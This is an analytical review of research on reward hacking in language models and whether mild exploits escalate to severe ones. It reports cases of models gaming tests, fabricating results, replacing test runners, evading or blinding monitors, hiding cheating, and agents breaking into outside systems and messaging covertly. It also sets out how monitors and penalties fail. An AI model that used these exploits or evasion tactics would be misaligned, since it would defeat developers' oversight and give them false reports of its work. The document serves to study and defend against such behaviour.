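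Exploits can also carry over between very different kinds of task. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it received no reward for sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Yudelson and Ivanov describe a study by Taylor and colleagues, who used supervised training on harmless examples of reward hacking, many of which had nothing to do with computers. The models then hacked unfamiliar tasks, including some where the hacks were more serious.

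Training a model to have a good character may not prevent this. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of GPT-OSS-20b to follow a set of rules or values and then rewarded them for hacking in some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. The models still hacked in new coding tasks with impossible tests.

Researchers disagree about what the models learn from such training. Because the method of cheating changed between tasks, Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learn a general disposition to exploit whatever is measured. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models mostly learned a set of techniques, such as reading the test file and returning the expected output, plus a mild tendency to use them.

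Yudelson and Ivanov's evidence is more relevant to distant strategies, because some of their test environments required a search for the exploit. In one, the model had to find its way through a maze, and the file that computed its reward was somewhere on the same computer. Models usually didn't look around, but the few times one did and found the file, it successfully exploited it. In other environments, the models tried the first exploit they thought of and stopped, even if it hadn't worked. A penalty for long answers during training may have contributed to this.

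So reward for mild exploits carries over most strongly to other exploits that take little effort. This gives the optimist some reassurance, because an extreme exploit would probably require a long search with many failures along the way. But the reassurance is limited, because developers want models to keep searching after a failure when fixing ordinary software. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the gap is partly due to ability.

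Their training run also included one clear case of escalation. The designers had built an environment with many kinds of tests so that no single exploit would work on all of them, but both models found one that did, by replacing the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. This is closer to seizing control of the scoring system than any change to a test file, although it remained a minority of the models' hacks. Milder exploits were earning reward in the same run, so the example is compatible with premise 4. However, the designers had examined their environment and concluded that this route did not exist.

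### Planning an exploit during one attempt

A policy that guesses each move independently will almost never produce a five-move exploit, but a model that reasons before acting only has to think of one unlikely plan, which then makes every later move more likely without any update to the weights. Suppose the model thinks of the whole plan in one rollout in 1,000 and then makes each move correctly 90% of the time. It completes the exploit in about one rollout in 1,700, or about once every seven batches of 256 rollouts.

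Planning also makes valleys easier to cross. In the two-step model, training discouraged the first step until the second succeeded more than 9% of the time. A model that has read the scoring program and found a flaw in it may already succeed at the second step far more often than that. It can also skip the first step when it finds no flaw, which avoids most of the penalty.

The 2025 survey *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* collects cases that look like this. In earlier systems, exploits were mostly accidents that a learner came across by trying things at random. More recent models often reason about how someone will evaluate them and then choose an exploit:

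- Palisade Research asked language models to win at chess against a strong program. Two of them, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, sometimes replaced the opponent with a dummy version or overwrote the board with a winning position.
- The evaluation group METR asked o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. After failing several times, it made the script copy a finished model and add random noise, so that the result looked like the product of training.
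- During one of OpenAI's training runs, a model that was supposed to repair a program replaced a missing software library with an empty stand-in. It then did the same to 19 other files until all the tests passed.

The first two were tests of finished models, so the models could not have learned the exploit gradually from reward in that task. The third happened during training, where reward could have strengthened the behavior.

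Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, asked models to build a machine learning system in five stages and report its accuracy. Each step of the reasoning is visible for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It read the program that checks submissions and worked out that the program never opens the trained system. It then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file. Across all models, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification in the model's reasoning.

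Thaman's examples also count against premise 2, that exploits are long. In another task, the honest solution took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 used two to list the files in the task folder, find one that held the answers, and copy them. When an exploit is shorter than the honest solution, the difficulty of long sequences hinders the honest solution more than the exploit.

### Learning from failure without an update

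McKee-Reid and colleagues measured how much reflection helps a model find an exploit. They used the fourth environment of Anthropic's sequence, in which the model has to edit a checklist file to earn a high reward. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. They then let it try repeatedly within one conversation, and after each failure they showed it its reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. It found the exploit in 2% of these conversations, and stronger models found it in up to 97%.

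Allowing several attempts per conversation explains part of the increase, but not most of it. At ten attempts per conversation, success in 2% of conversations would be about one success in 500 attempts, whereas zero in 10,000 suggests a rate below one in 3,000. The model can also learn from failed attempts within a conversation, whereas GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all score zero. A model that reads "0" next to an honest answer can infer that honesty doesn't earn reward in this task. Its weights don't change between attempts, so limits on the size of updates can't prevent this discovery.

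McKee-Reid and colleagues repeated Anthropic's sequence, but trained the model on successful attempts from conversations with reflection. In two of three runs, the final model tampered with its reward function at least occasionally, even though it had only one attempt in the test. This never happened with ordinary sampling and the same amount of generated text. The experiment was small, and tampering remained very rare.

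Reflection alone never led to reward tampering. That makes the 2% and 97% less alarming, because reflection led only to exploits that were easy to reach within the task. Thaman's results also suggest that planned exploits depend heavily on access. Simple changes to the environment, such as removing files the task didn't require, cut the exploit rate by 88% without reducing the number of tasks models completed.

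Long plans also need reliability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step plan in 12% of attempts, but at 50% per step it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Planning can lead a policy to try a sequence it would otherwise never try, but the policy may still make a mistake while carrying it out. Ordinary training steadily makes such mistakes less likely, because long honest tasks require the same reliability.

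### Exploits in simple grid worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using a text version of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. In each puzzle, an agent moves around a grid and collects a visible reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. Four large models played without training on the puzzles, and they often earned much more visible reward than hidden score. In one puzzle, the agent can water tomatoes or step on a tile that makes them all look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 in visible reward on this puzzle and 3.4 in hidden score.

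These exploits appeared without task-specific training, but they are weak evidence of planning. The prompt showed the models the grid and the possible moves but didn't explain the goal or the reward, so a model could easily take a shortcut without knowing it was forbidden. In one world, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. All four models took it whether or not the supervisor was there, which looks more like a preference for short routes than a plan to avoid detection.

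The boat race is similar. The agent earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction and is supposed to complete laps. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single arrow, and noted in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. It earned a visible reward of 9.4, while a model that completed laps earned 24.1. A model that had planned to maximize its reward would have done laps.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the visible reward. Before training, these models scored poorly on both the visible reward and the hidden score, with no comparable gap between the two, but training produced one. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to go back and forth across an arrow, which earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Laps would have earned about 50 on both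 measures, but the models never tried one, and adding an entropy bonus didn't change the result. Here the exploit was much closer to the starting policy than the honest strategy was.

### A jump or a trained skill

When a model carries out a planned exploit that it has never practiced, it has made a jump on that task, but it may not have made one relative to everything it has been trained on. The 2025 survey notes that nearly all of its examples come from models with extensive reinforcement learning. It suggests that this training may have taught them to persist after failures, look for unusual solutions, and think about how their work will be checked, all of which help with honest tasks. Some models may also have earned reward for exploits that their developers missed.

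Thaman compared two models with the same pretraining but different later training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, used exploits in 0.6% of its attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a skill or habit that carries over to new tasks.

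But the two models differ in more than the use of reinforcement learning. The worked examples may have taught DeepSeek-V3 to follow instructions conscientiously, in which case part of the gap exists because R1-Zero wasn't trained on them. Reinforcement learning also doesn't inevitably lead to exploits. Anthropic uses it to train its models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used no exploits on the same tasks. However, Thaman found that models with rates near zero used exploits more often on harder versions of the tasks.

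OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, studied part of o3's training, before any safety training. They tracked what they call *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when the task doesn't mention this. Metagaming increased during the training, both in alignment tests and in difficult engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often.

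The most likely explanation for the increase in metagaming is that thinking about the grader helps with honest work. For example, a programmer who wonders what the hidden tests will cover writes code that passes more of them. Reward for exploits apparently doesn't explain the increase, because successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments, at least as far as OpenAI could observe. Longer reasoning doesn't explain it either, because metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

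If this is right, some of the stepping stones toward a planned exploit are not themselves exploits. A model could earn reward on thousands of honest tasks for finding out how its work is checked, and would then need only one more reasoning step to use that knowledge for an exploit. Premise 4 could still be true in the sense that training rewarded every skill the exploit requires, but it would no longer be reassuring, because a developer who looked for a series of increasingly serious exploits would not find one.

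In the same study, the rate of misaligned actions in the alignment tests went up and down as metagaming increased, with no significant overall change. The rate was already high in many of those tests, so it didn't always have much room to rise. Still, a model can become much better at reasoning about its grader without acting against its developers more often. Whether it starts acting against them more often may depend on whether such actions earn more reward than the honest work it already does.

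## Whether the steps toward extreme exploits are rewarded

Premise 5 of the optimistic argument holds that rewarded stepping stones toward extreme exploits are usually missing. In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, raised a similar objection to predictions of *scheming*, in which a model plays along with its training in order to gain power later. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way of training a neural network through many small changes to its weights.)

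Carlsmith borrows an example from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, in which a model's goal is to get gold coins, but only within its current task. A model with the goal of getting gold coins for all time might score higher, because it would have a reason to do whatever its training rewards. But training can't "hop" from the first goal to the second. Each tiny change to the weights has to raise the reward, and a model whose goal extends only slightly further into the future may score no better.

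Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection but doesn't rule out a gradual path, because a large network has so many weights that training might "find a way" through some combination of them. He hasn't analyzed the question in depth. The objection applies only to goals that training builds because they lead to higher scores. A long-term goal that arises for some other reason could lead to scheming without such a path.

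Carlsmith's argument is about goals and weights, while premise 5 is about behavior that the policy samples. A schemer and an honest model may produce identical rollouts, in which case the reward can't favor either. An exploit changes the score as soon as the policy samples it, so training can respond to it more easily than to a hidden goal. Having many weights gives training more directions to move in, but this helps less here than his reservation suggests. Until a rollout contains the exploit or a useful part of it, nothing in the samples favors the directions that lead to it. Whether a path exists therefore depends on what the policy can sample and what the scoring rule rewards.

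### Four steps up a ladder

Consider a coding model that earns 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Its exploits could become more severe in four steps:

1. It special-cases the tests, writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer.
2. It edits the tests.
3. It alters the scoring program, which runs the tests and records the result.
4. It acts outside the task to secure the reward, for example by breaking into another computer that holds the answers.

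Special-casing is close to honest programming, since it takes only a few "if" statements and some knowledge of the expected answers. It earns more reward than an honest attempt on any problem the model can't solve. Developers can prevent it from being rewarded by hiding some tests.

Editing the tests is also a small step for a model that has learned to open and change files through ordinary software repair. But it earns more reward than special-casing only if special-casing sometimes fails. The developer can easily catch the edits by comparing the test files before and after, or make them useless by restoring the original tests before scoring.

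The distance to the third step varies most. If the scoring program is in the same folder as the tests, altering it takes about the same skill as editing them, and two models replaced such a program in Yudelson and Ivanov's training run. If it runs on a separate machine, altering it takes many more steps. A half-finished attempt may crash the scoring and earn 0, so it can easily score worse than honest work. A successful alteration earns no more reward than a successful edit to the tests, unless a monitor penalizes the edit and the altered program switches that monitor off.

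The fourth step doesn't have to come after the third. A model that looks up documentation online may find a posted solution to its task and copy it without tampering with anything. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of cheating it has seen consists of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. It adds that developers often want models to find shortcuts, which makes the line hard to draw during training. A model could therefore reach this step from ordinary research, first by copying public answers and later by bypassing a restriction to get private ones. A developer who watched only for edited tests would miss this route.

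### When the climb stops and restarts

Under pass-or-fail scoring, once a policy has found an exploit that always works, more extreme exploits earn no extra reward. Suppose a policy usually uses a method that passes with probability r, but with probability q it edits the tests, which always passes. The expected policy gradient on the log-odds of editing is then q(1 − q)(1 − r), which is zero when r is 1.

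In the following cases, the policy initially edits the tests in one rollout in 1,000. Times are in the units of the earlier toy model.

| The policy's usual method | How often it passes | Approximate time until the policy edits the tests half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing that always works | 100% | Never |
| Special-casing that sometimes fails | 90% | 10,000 |
| Honest work, after a patch stops special-casing | 50% | 2,000 |
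| Honest work on harder problems, after the same patch | 5% | 1,100 |

The first row gives some support to the optimistic view. As long as an easy exploit works every time, a model gets no extra reward for finding a more severe one, so mild reward hacking may even protect against severe reward hacking. But developers patch the exploits they notice and replace tasks that a model has mastered with harder ones. Both changes lower r, so the next exploit starts to earn extra reward.

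A patch also doesn't undo everything the model has learned. Exploits often spread between tasks, so a policy that has practiced special-casing might edit tests in one rollout in 100 instead of one in 1,000. In the last row, this would cut the time from 1,100 units to about 110. A patch is most effective before the exploit becomes common.

There is some evidence from real models that hard tasks bring out more severe behavior. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. The agents had also turned a piece of shared software into a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about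 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents received no training reward during this evaluation, so the figures show what they had already learned to do when honest work failed. Time probably explains part of the effect, because agents rarely gave up and those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the message board. Still, the pattern fits the table's prediction for habits learned by training on tasks of mixed difficulty.

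### How large a penalty has to be

A developer who can't close a loophole can penalize its use. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives the general condition under which this fails. Training favors breaking a rule if doing so earns more reward on average than keeping it, even after penalties from a monitor that misses some violations.

The Qwen experiment with LeetCode problems allows a direct test. Without a countermeasure, the model ended up hacking 79% of the time. The researchers repeated the training with several kinds of monitor. When a perfect monitor canceled the reward for every hack, the final hacking rate was about 0%, and the model solved more problems honestly than one trained with no loophole.

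They also weakened the monitor by making it wrong 10% of the time. One of three runs then learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. A correct answer earned 3 points, proper formatting earned 0.5, and being flagged by the monitor lost 3. A hack therefore earned 0.5 points if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if the monitor missed it. Because the monitor caught nine in ten hacks, a hack earned 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure.

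More generally, with a penalty of this size, hacking still earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on any problem where the model's honest success rate is below the monitor's miss rate, which is 10% here. Ignoring false alarms, a penalty above about 3.3 would have made the average hack score lower than an honest failure. But a larger penalty also takes more reward from honest solutions that the monitor wrongly flags, and less accurate monitors already reduced how well the model learned to program.

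Chance also matters, especially early on. In the run that failed, the monitor missed a few hacks around step 50. When a batch contains only three hacks and the monitor misses one, the three average 1.5 points, which may be well above the batch average. If so, the update strengthens hacking, even if the penalty would have been large enough over many batches.

The researchers also tried *screening*, where the monitor removes hacks from the update instead of penalizing them. Even with a perfect monitor, hacking rose slowly to 0.9%. Attempts to overwrite the tests also increased, although no successful hack contributed to an update, probably because many of these attempts accompanied correct code and were rewarded along with it. This is direct evidence that training can strengthen a step toward an exploit even when the exploit itself earns no reward. Penalties worked better, probably because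 they pushed the model away from both hacks and behavior that resembled them.

How many hacks a monitor catches seems to matter more than its overall accuracy. A language model judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85–95% of hacks. Using the judge to apply a penalty still gave some protection, but when it was used for screening, two of three runs learned to hack.

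Baum warns that further training can also teach a model to evade its monitor, in which case more training makes it less safe. This may have happened in some of the Qwen runs. In runs where the model learned to hack, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training, while it changed little in the other runs. In one run, the model's answers became unusually long, and the judge was worse at spotting hacks in long answers. There were too few runs to be sure that evasion was the cause.

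### Setup steps that pay later

Extreme exploits have steps that earn no reward until the end. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to such steps when training stops passing the later reward back to them. The paper defines a *multi-step* reward hack as one in which at least two steps are needed for the reward and none is enough alone.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, received a programming problem in plain English. It first wrote ten test cases, which earned reward for being valid and correct. It then wrote the code, which earned reward for passing those tests. The first reward did not measure how thorough the tests were, so the model could write ten correct tests that all had the same answer, then write code that always returned that answer.

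Choosing easy tests didn't lower the model's reward at the first step, so the model could reach the exploit without going through a stage of lower reward. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests, and the model learned to write trivial ones. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

Farquhar and colleagues then trained the model with a method called MONA, in which each step learns only from its own immediate reward. The tests and the scoring stayed the same, but passing the tests in the second step no longer reinforced the choice of tests in the first. The model didn't learn the hack. It earned less measured reward, but its code did better on the thorough tests. The hack appeared in rollouts under both training methods, so the difference came from what training reinforced rather than from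 what the model tried.

A second experiment restored the reward. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant based on its rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model avoided the penalty almost completely but conveyed nationality through its tone. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances.

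MONA prevented this when a language model judged the rewritten text by itself. The researchers then scored the text by whether a frozen copy of the model made the right decision after reading it. This made the score depend on the outcome again, and the hack returned. So the model learned the setup step only when it was rewarded for what that step led to later.

The third experiment is a small grid world with two blocks and a hole. Pushing a block into the hole earns 1, and every other move loses 0.01. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a block falling in, so the agent is supposed to collect only one reward. But the agent can push one block in front of the camera first, then push both into the hole. The reward for the second block offsets the penalty for 100 moves, far more than the detour takes, so blocking the camera earns a higher total.

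Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead the agent was trained to look. An agent that considered only its next move, plus an overseer's rating of how useful that move was, pushed in one block as intended. When trained to look further ahead, the agent began to block the camera. These agents learned by value iteration, as in Turner's example of the distant drug, so they didn't have to discover the trick by trial and error. The experiment shows that the reward favored blocking the camera, but not how quickly an agent that learns from its own attempts would discover this.

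The experiments are strong evidence that later reward can reinforce setup steps that no scoring rule includes. They also give the optimist a way to make premise 5 true by design, at least for multi-step exploits. But MONA doesn't stop exploits that take a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers. It also prevents a model from learning good strategies whose value an overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025. Developers who train agents for long tasks generally want a reward at the end to strengthen the steps that led to it, and such a reward also strengthens the setup steps of an exploit.

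### Exploits that followed useful skills

In a 2019 experiment, simulated agents found exploits after learning a series of skills that had each been useful. OpenAI trained two teams of these agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned reward while all of them stayed out of sight, and the seekers earned reward when they could see a hider.

The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place. The seekers then found a flaw in the simulation that let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. They used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and "surfed" it over to the shelter. The hiders eventually learned to lock all the boxes first.

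Nobody had planned this exploit or rewarded progress toward it. But agents had already earned reward in ordinary play by moving boxes and climbing ramps, and an agent that had learned neither skill could hardly have surfed a box. Each successful defense also made the previous strategy useless, much as a patch does, so agents were again rewarded for finding a new one. The teams started with random play and needed hundreds of millions of games to get this far, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning with many of the skills it needs.

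OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the closest thing to a modern record of this process. The company reviewed millions of rollouts, including those from the training runs behind the models involved. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it, and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools couldn't set one. It explored its environment, found a way to take control of the machine, and changed the time, which also earned reward.

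Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and probing systems outside the task increased over at least one of them. Both behaviors are in the upper half of the ladder, and both earned reward in ordinary training that nobody had designed to encourage them. They also appeared where we would expect from the table. OpenAI tries to fix broken tasks, but at this scale it can't ensure that every problem is solvable in the intended way, and honest work on an unsolvable task never earns reward.

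The message board also had precursors in training. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. Agents without the tool sometimes left notes in shared systems, often just as memory for themselves. Other agents found the notes, concluded that they weren't alone, and began exchanging messages. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same during training, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. Writing notes to oneself is harmless and useful, so a search for mild exploits would not have identified it as a stepping stone.

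This is the best available evidence against premise 5, but it is retrospective. OpenAI didn't repeat the training without these rewards to see whether the break-in would still have happened, and the agents might have planned it from what they already knew about computer security. The evidence also fits premise 4, since the models had earned reward for many parts of the break-in. It does show that a chain can form unnoticed, even at a company that looks for reward hacking.

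### Whether stronger training will find openings

The best argument for optimism is that the last steps toward an extreme exploit are much harder than the first, because partial tampering with a scoring system usually achieves nothing. Some of OpenAI's models tried to hide their cheating by erasing or altering records of their actions, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the records its graders and monitors use. OpenAI has also patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that developers could probably detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, though they didn't expect this to last as models improve.

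However, tampering that achieves nothing doesn't necessarily disappear during training. If a model copies an answer and then fails to hide the copying, the rollout still earns reward for the answer as long as nobody notices. Training then reinforces the failed attempt to hide it too, as it did the useless test functions in the Qwen experiment. Training discourages failed tampering only if the failure lowers the score, so a developer who wants to discourage it has to penalize attempts as well as successes. A company also can't infer much about unknown hacks from the share of known ones it has patched, and OpenAI found some hacks only after the break-in.

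The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the opposing case in August 2026, arguing that reward hacking is a model correctly finding the maximum of a reward its designers specified badly. On this view, honest behavior is like water in a container that could leak in many places. Developers plug the leaks one at a time, while longer tasks create more possible leaks and stronger training raises the pressure. Like Carlsmith, Millidge appeals to high-dimensional spaces, where any resting point has too many ways out for developers to block them all.

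This argument is more convincing for exploits that a policy sometimes samples than for those it never does, because policy gradient training learns only from differences in reward between rollouts. Millidge accepts that some strategies are too far away for training to reach. A program that plays Go could in theory win by hacking the computer it runs on, but this is so different from playing Go that training effectively can't find it. For an agent that practices hacking all day, he points out, breaking out of its test environment is close to what it already does.

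Paul Christiano's recent warnings are broader. In lectures in November 2026, he said the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He has also observed that AI systems already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). According to Patel's summary of his views in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

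Christiano's example of what worries him came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. As Field describes it, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site to complete its task, and a human maintainer got in the way. The agent tried to hide what it had done, then created a second identity that posed as a user and argued for accepting the code. This was an evaluation, so it can't show which of these steps training had rewarded. But honest tasks reward both persuading people and working around obstacles, and the agent seems to have combined the two when its first method failed.

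The two sides may disagree more about the number of tasks than about any single task. Premise 5 says that rewarded chains are *usually* missing, which could be true and still offer little safety. If one training environment in 1,000 contains a complete chain to a severe exploit, a developer with 10,000 environments should expect about ten such chains. The chance of having none is about one in 22,000. An optimist can reply that a behavior rewarded in only ten of 10,000 environments gets very little practice. This reply is weak if what the model learns in those ten environments spreads to its behavior elsewhere.

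Millidge also thinks developers could do much more about this. He proposes letting an agent appeal when a task is impossible, with evidence that another program can check, and rewarding it for judging accurately whether the appeal will succeed. Exploits have the greatest advantage on impossible tasks, where honest work receives a reward of 0 and even an exploit that works one time in a hundred is an improvement. If a correct appeal received half the normal reward, an exploit would have to succeed more than half the time to receive a higher average reward than appealing.
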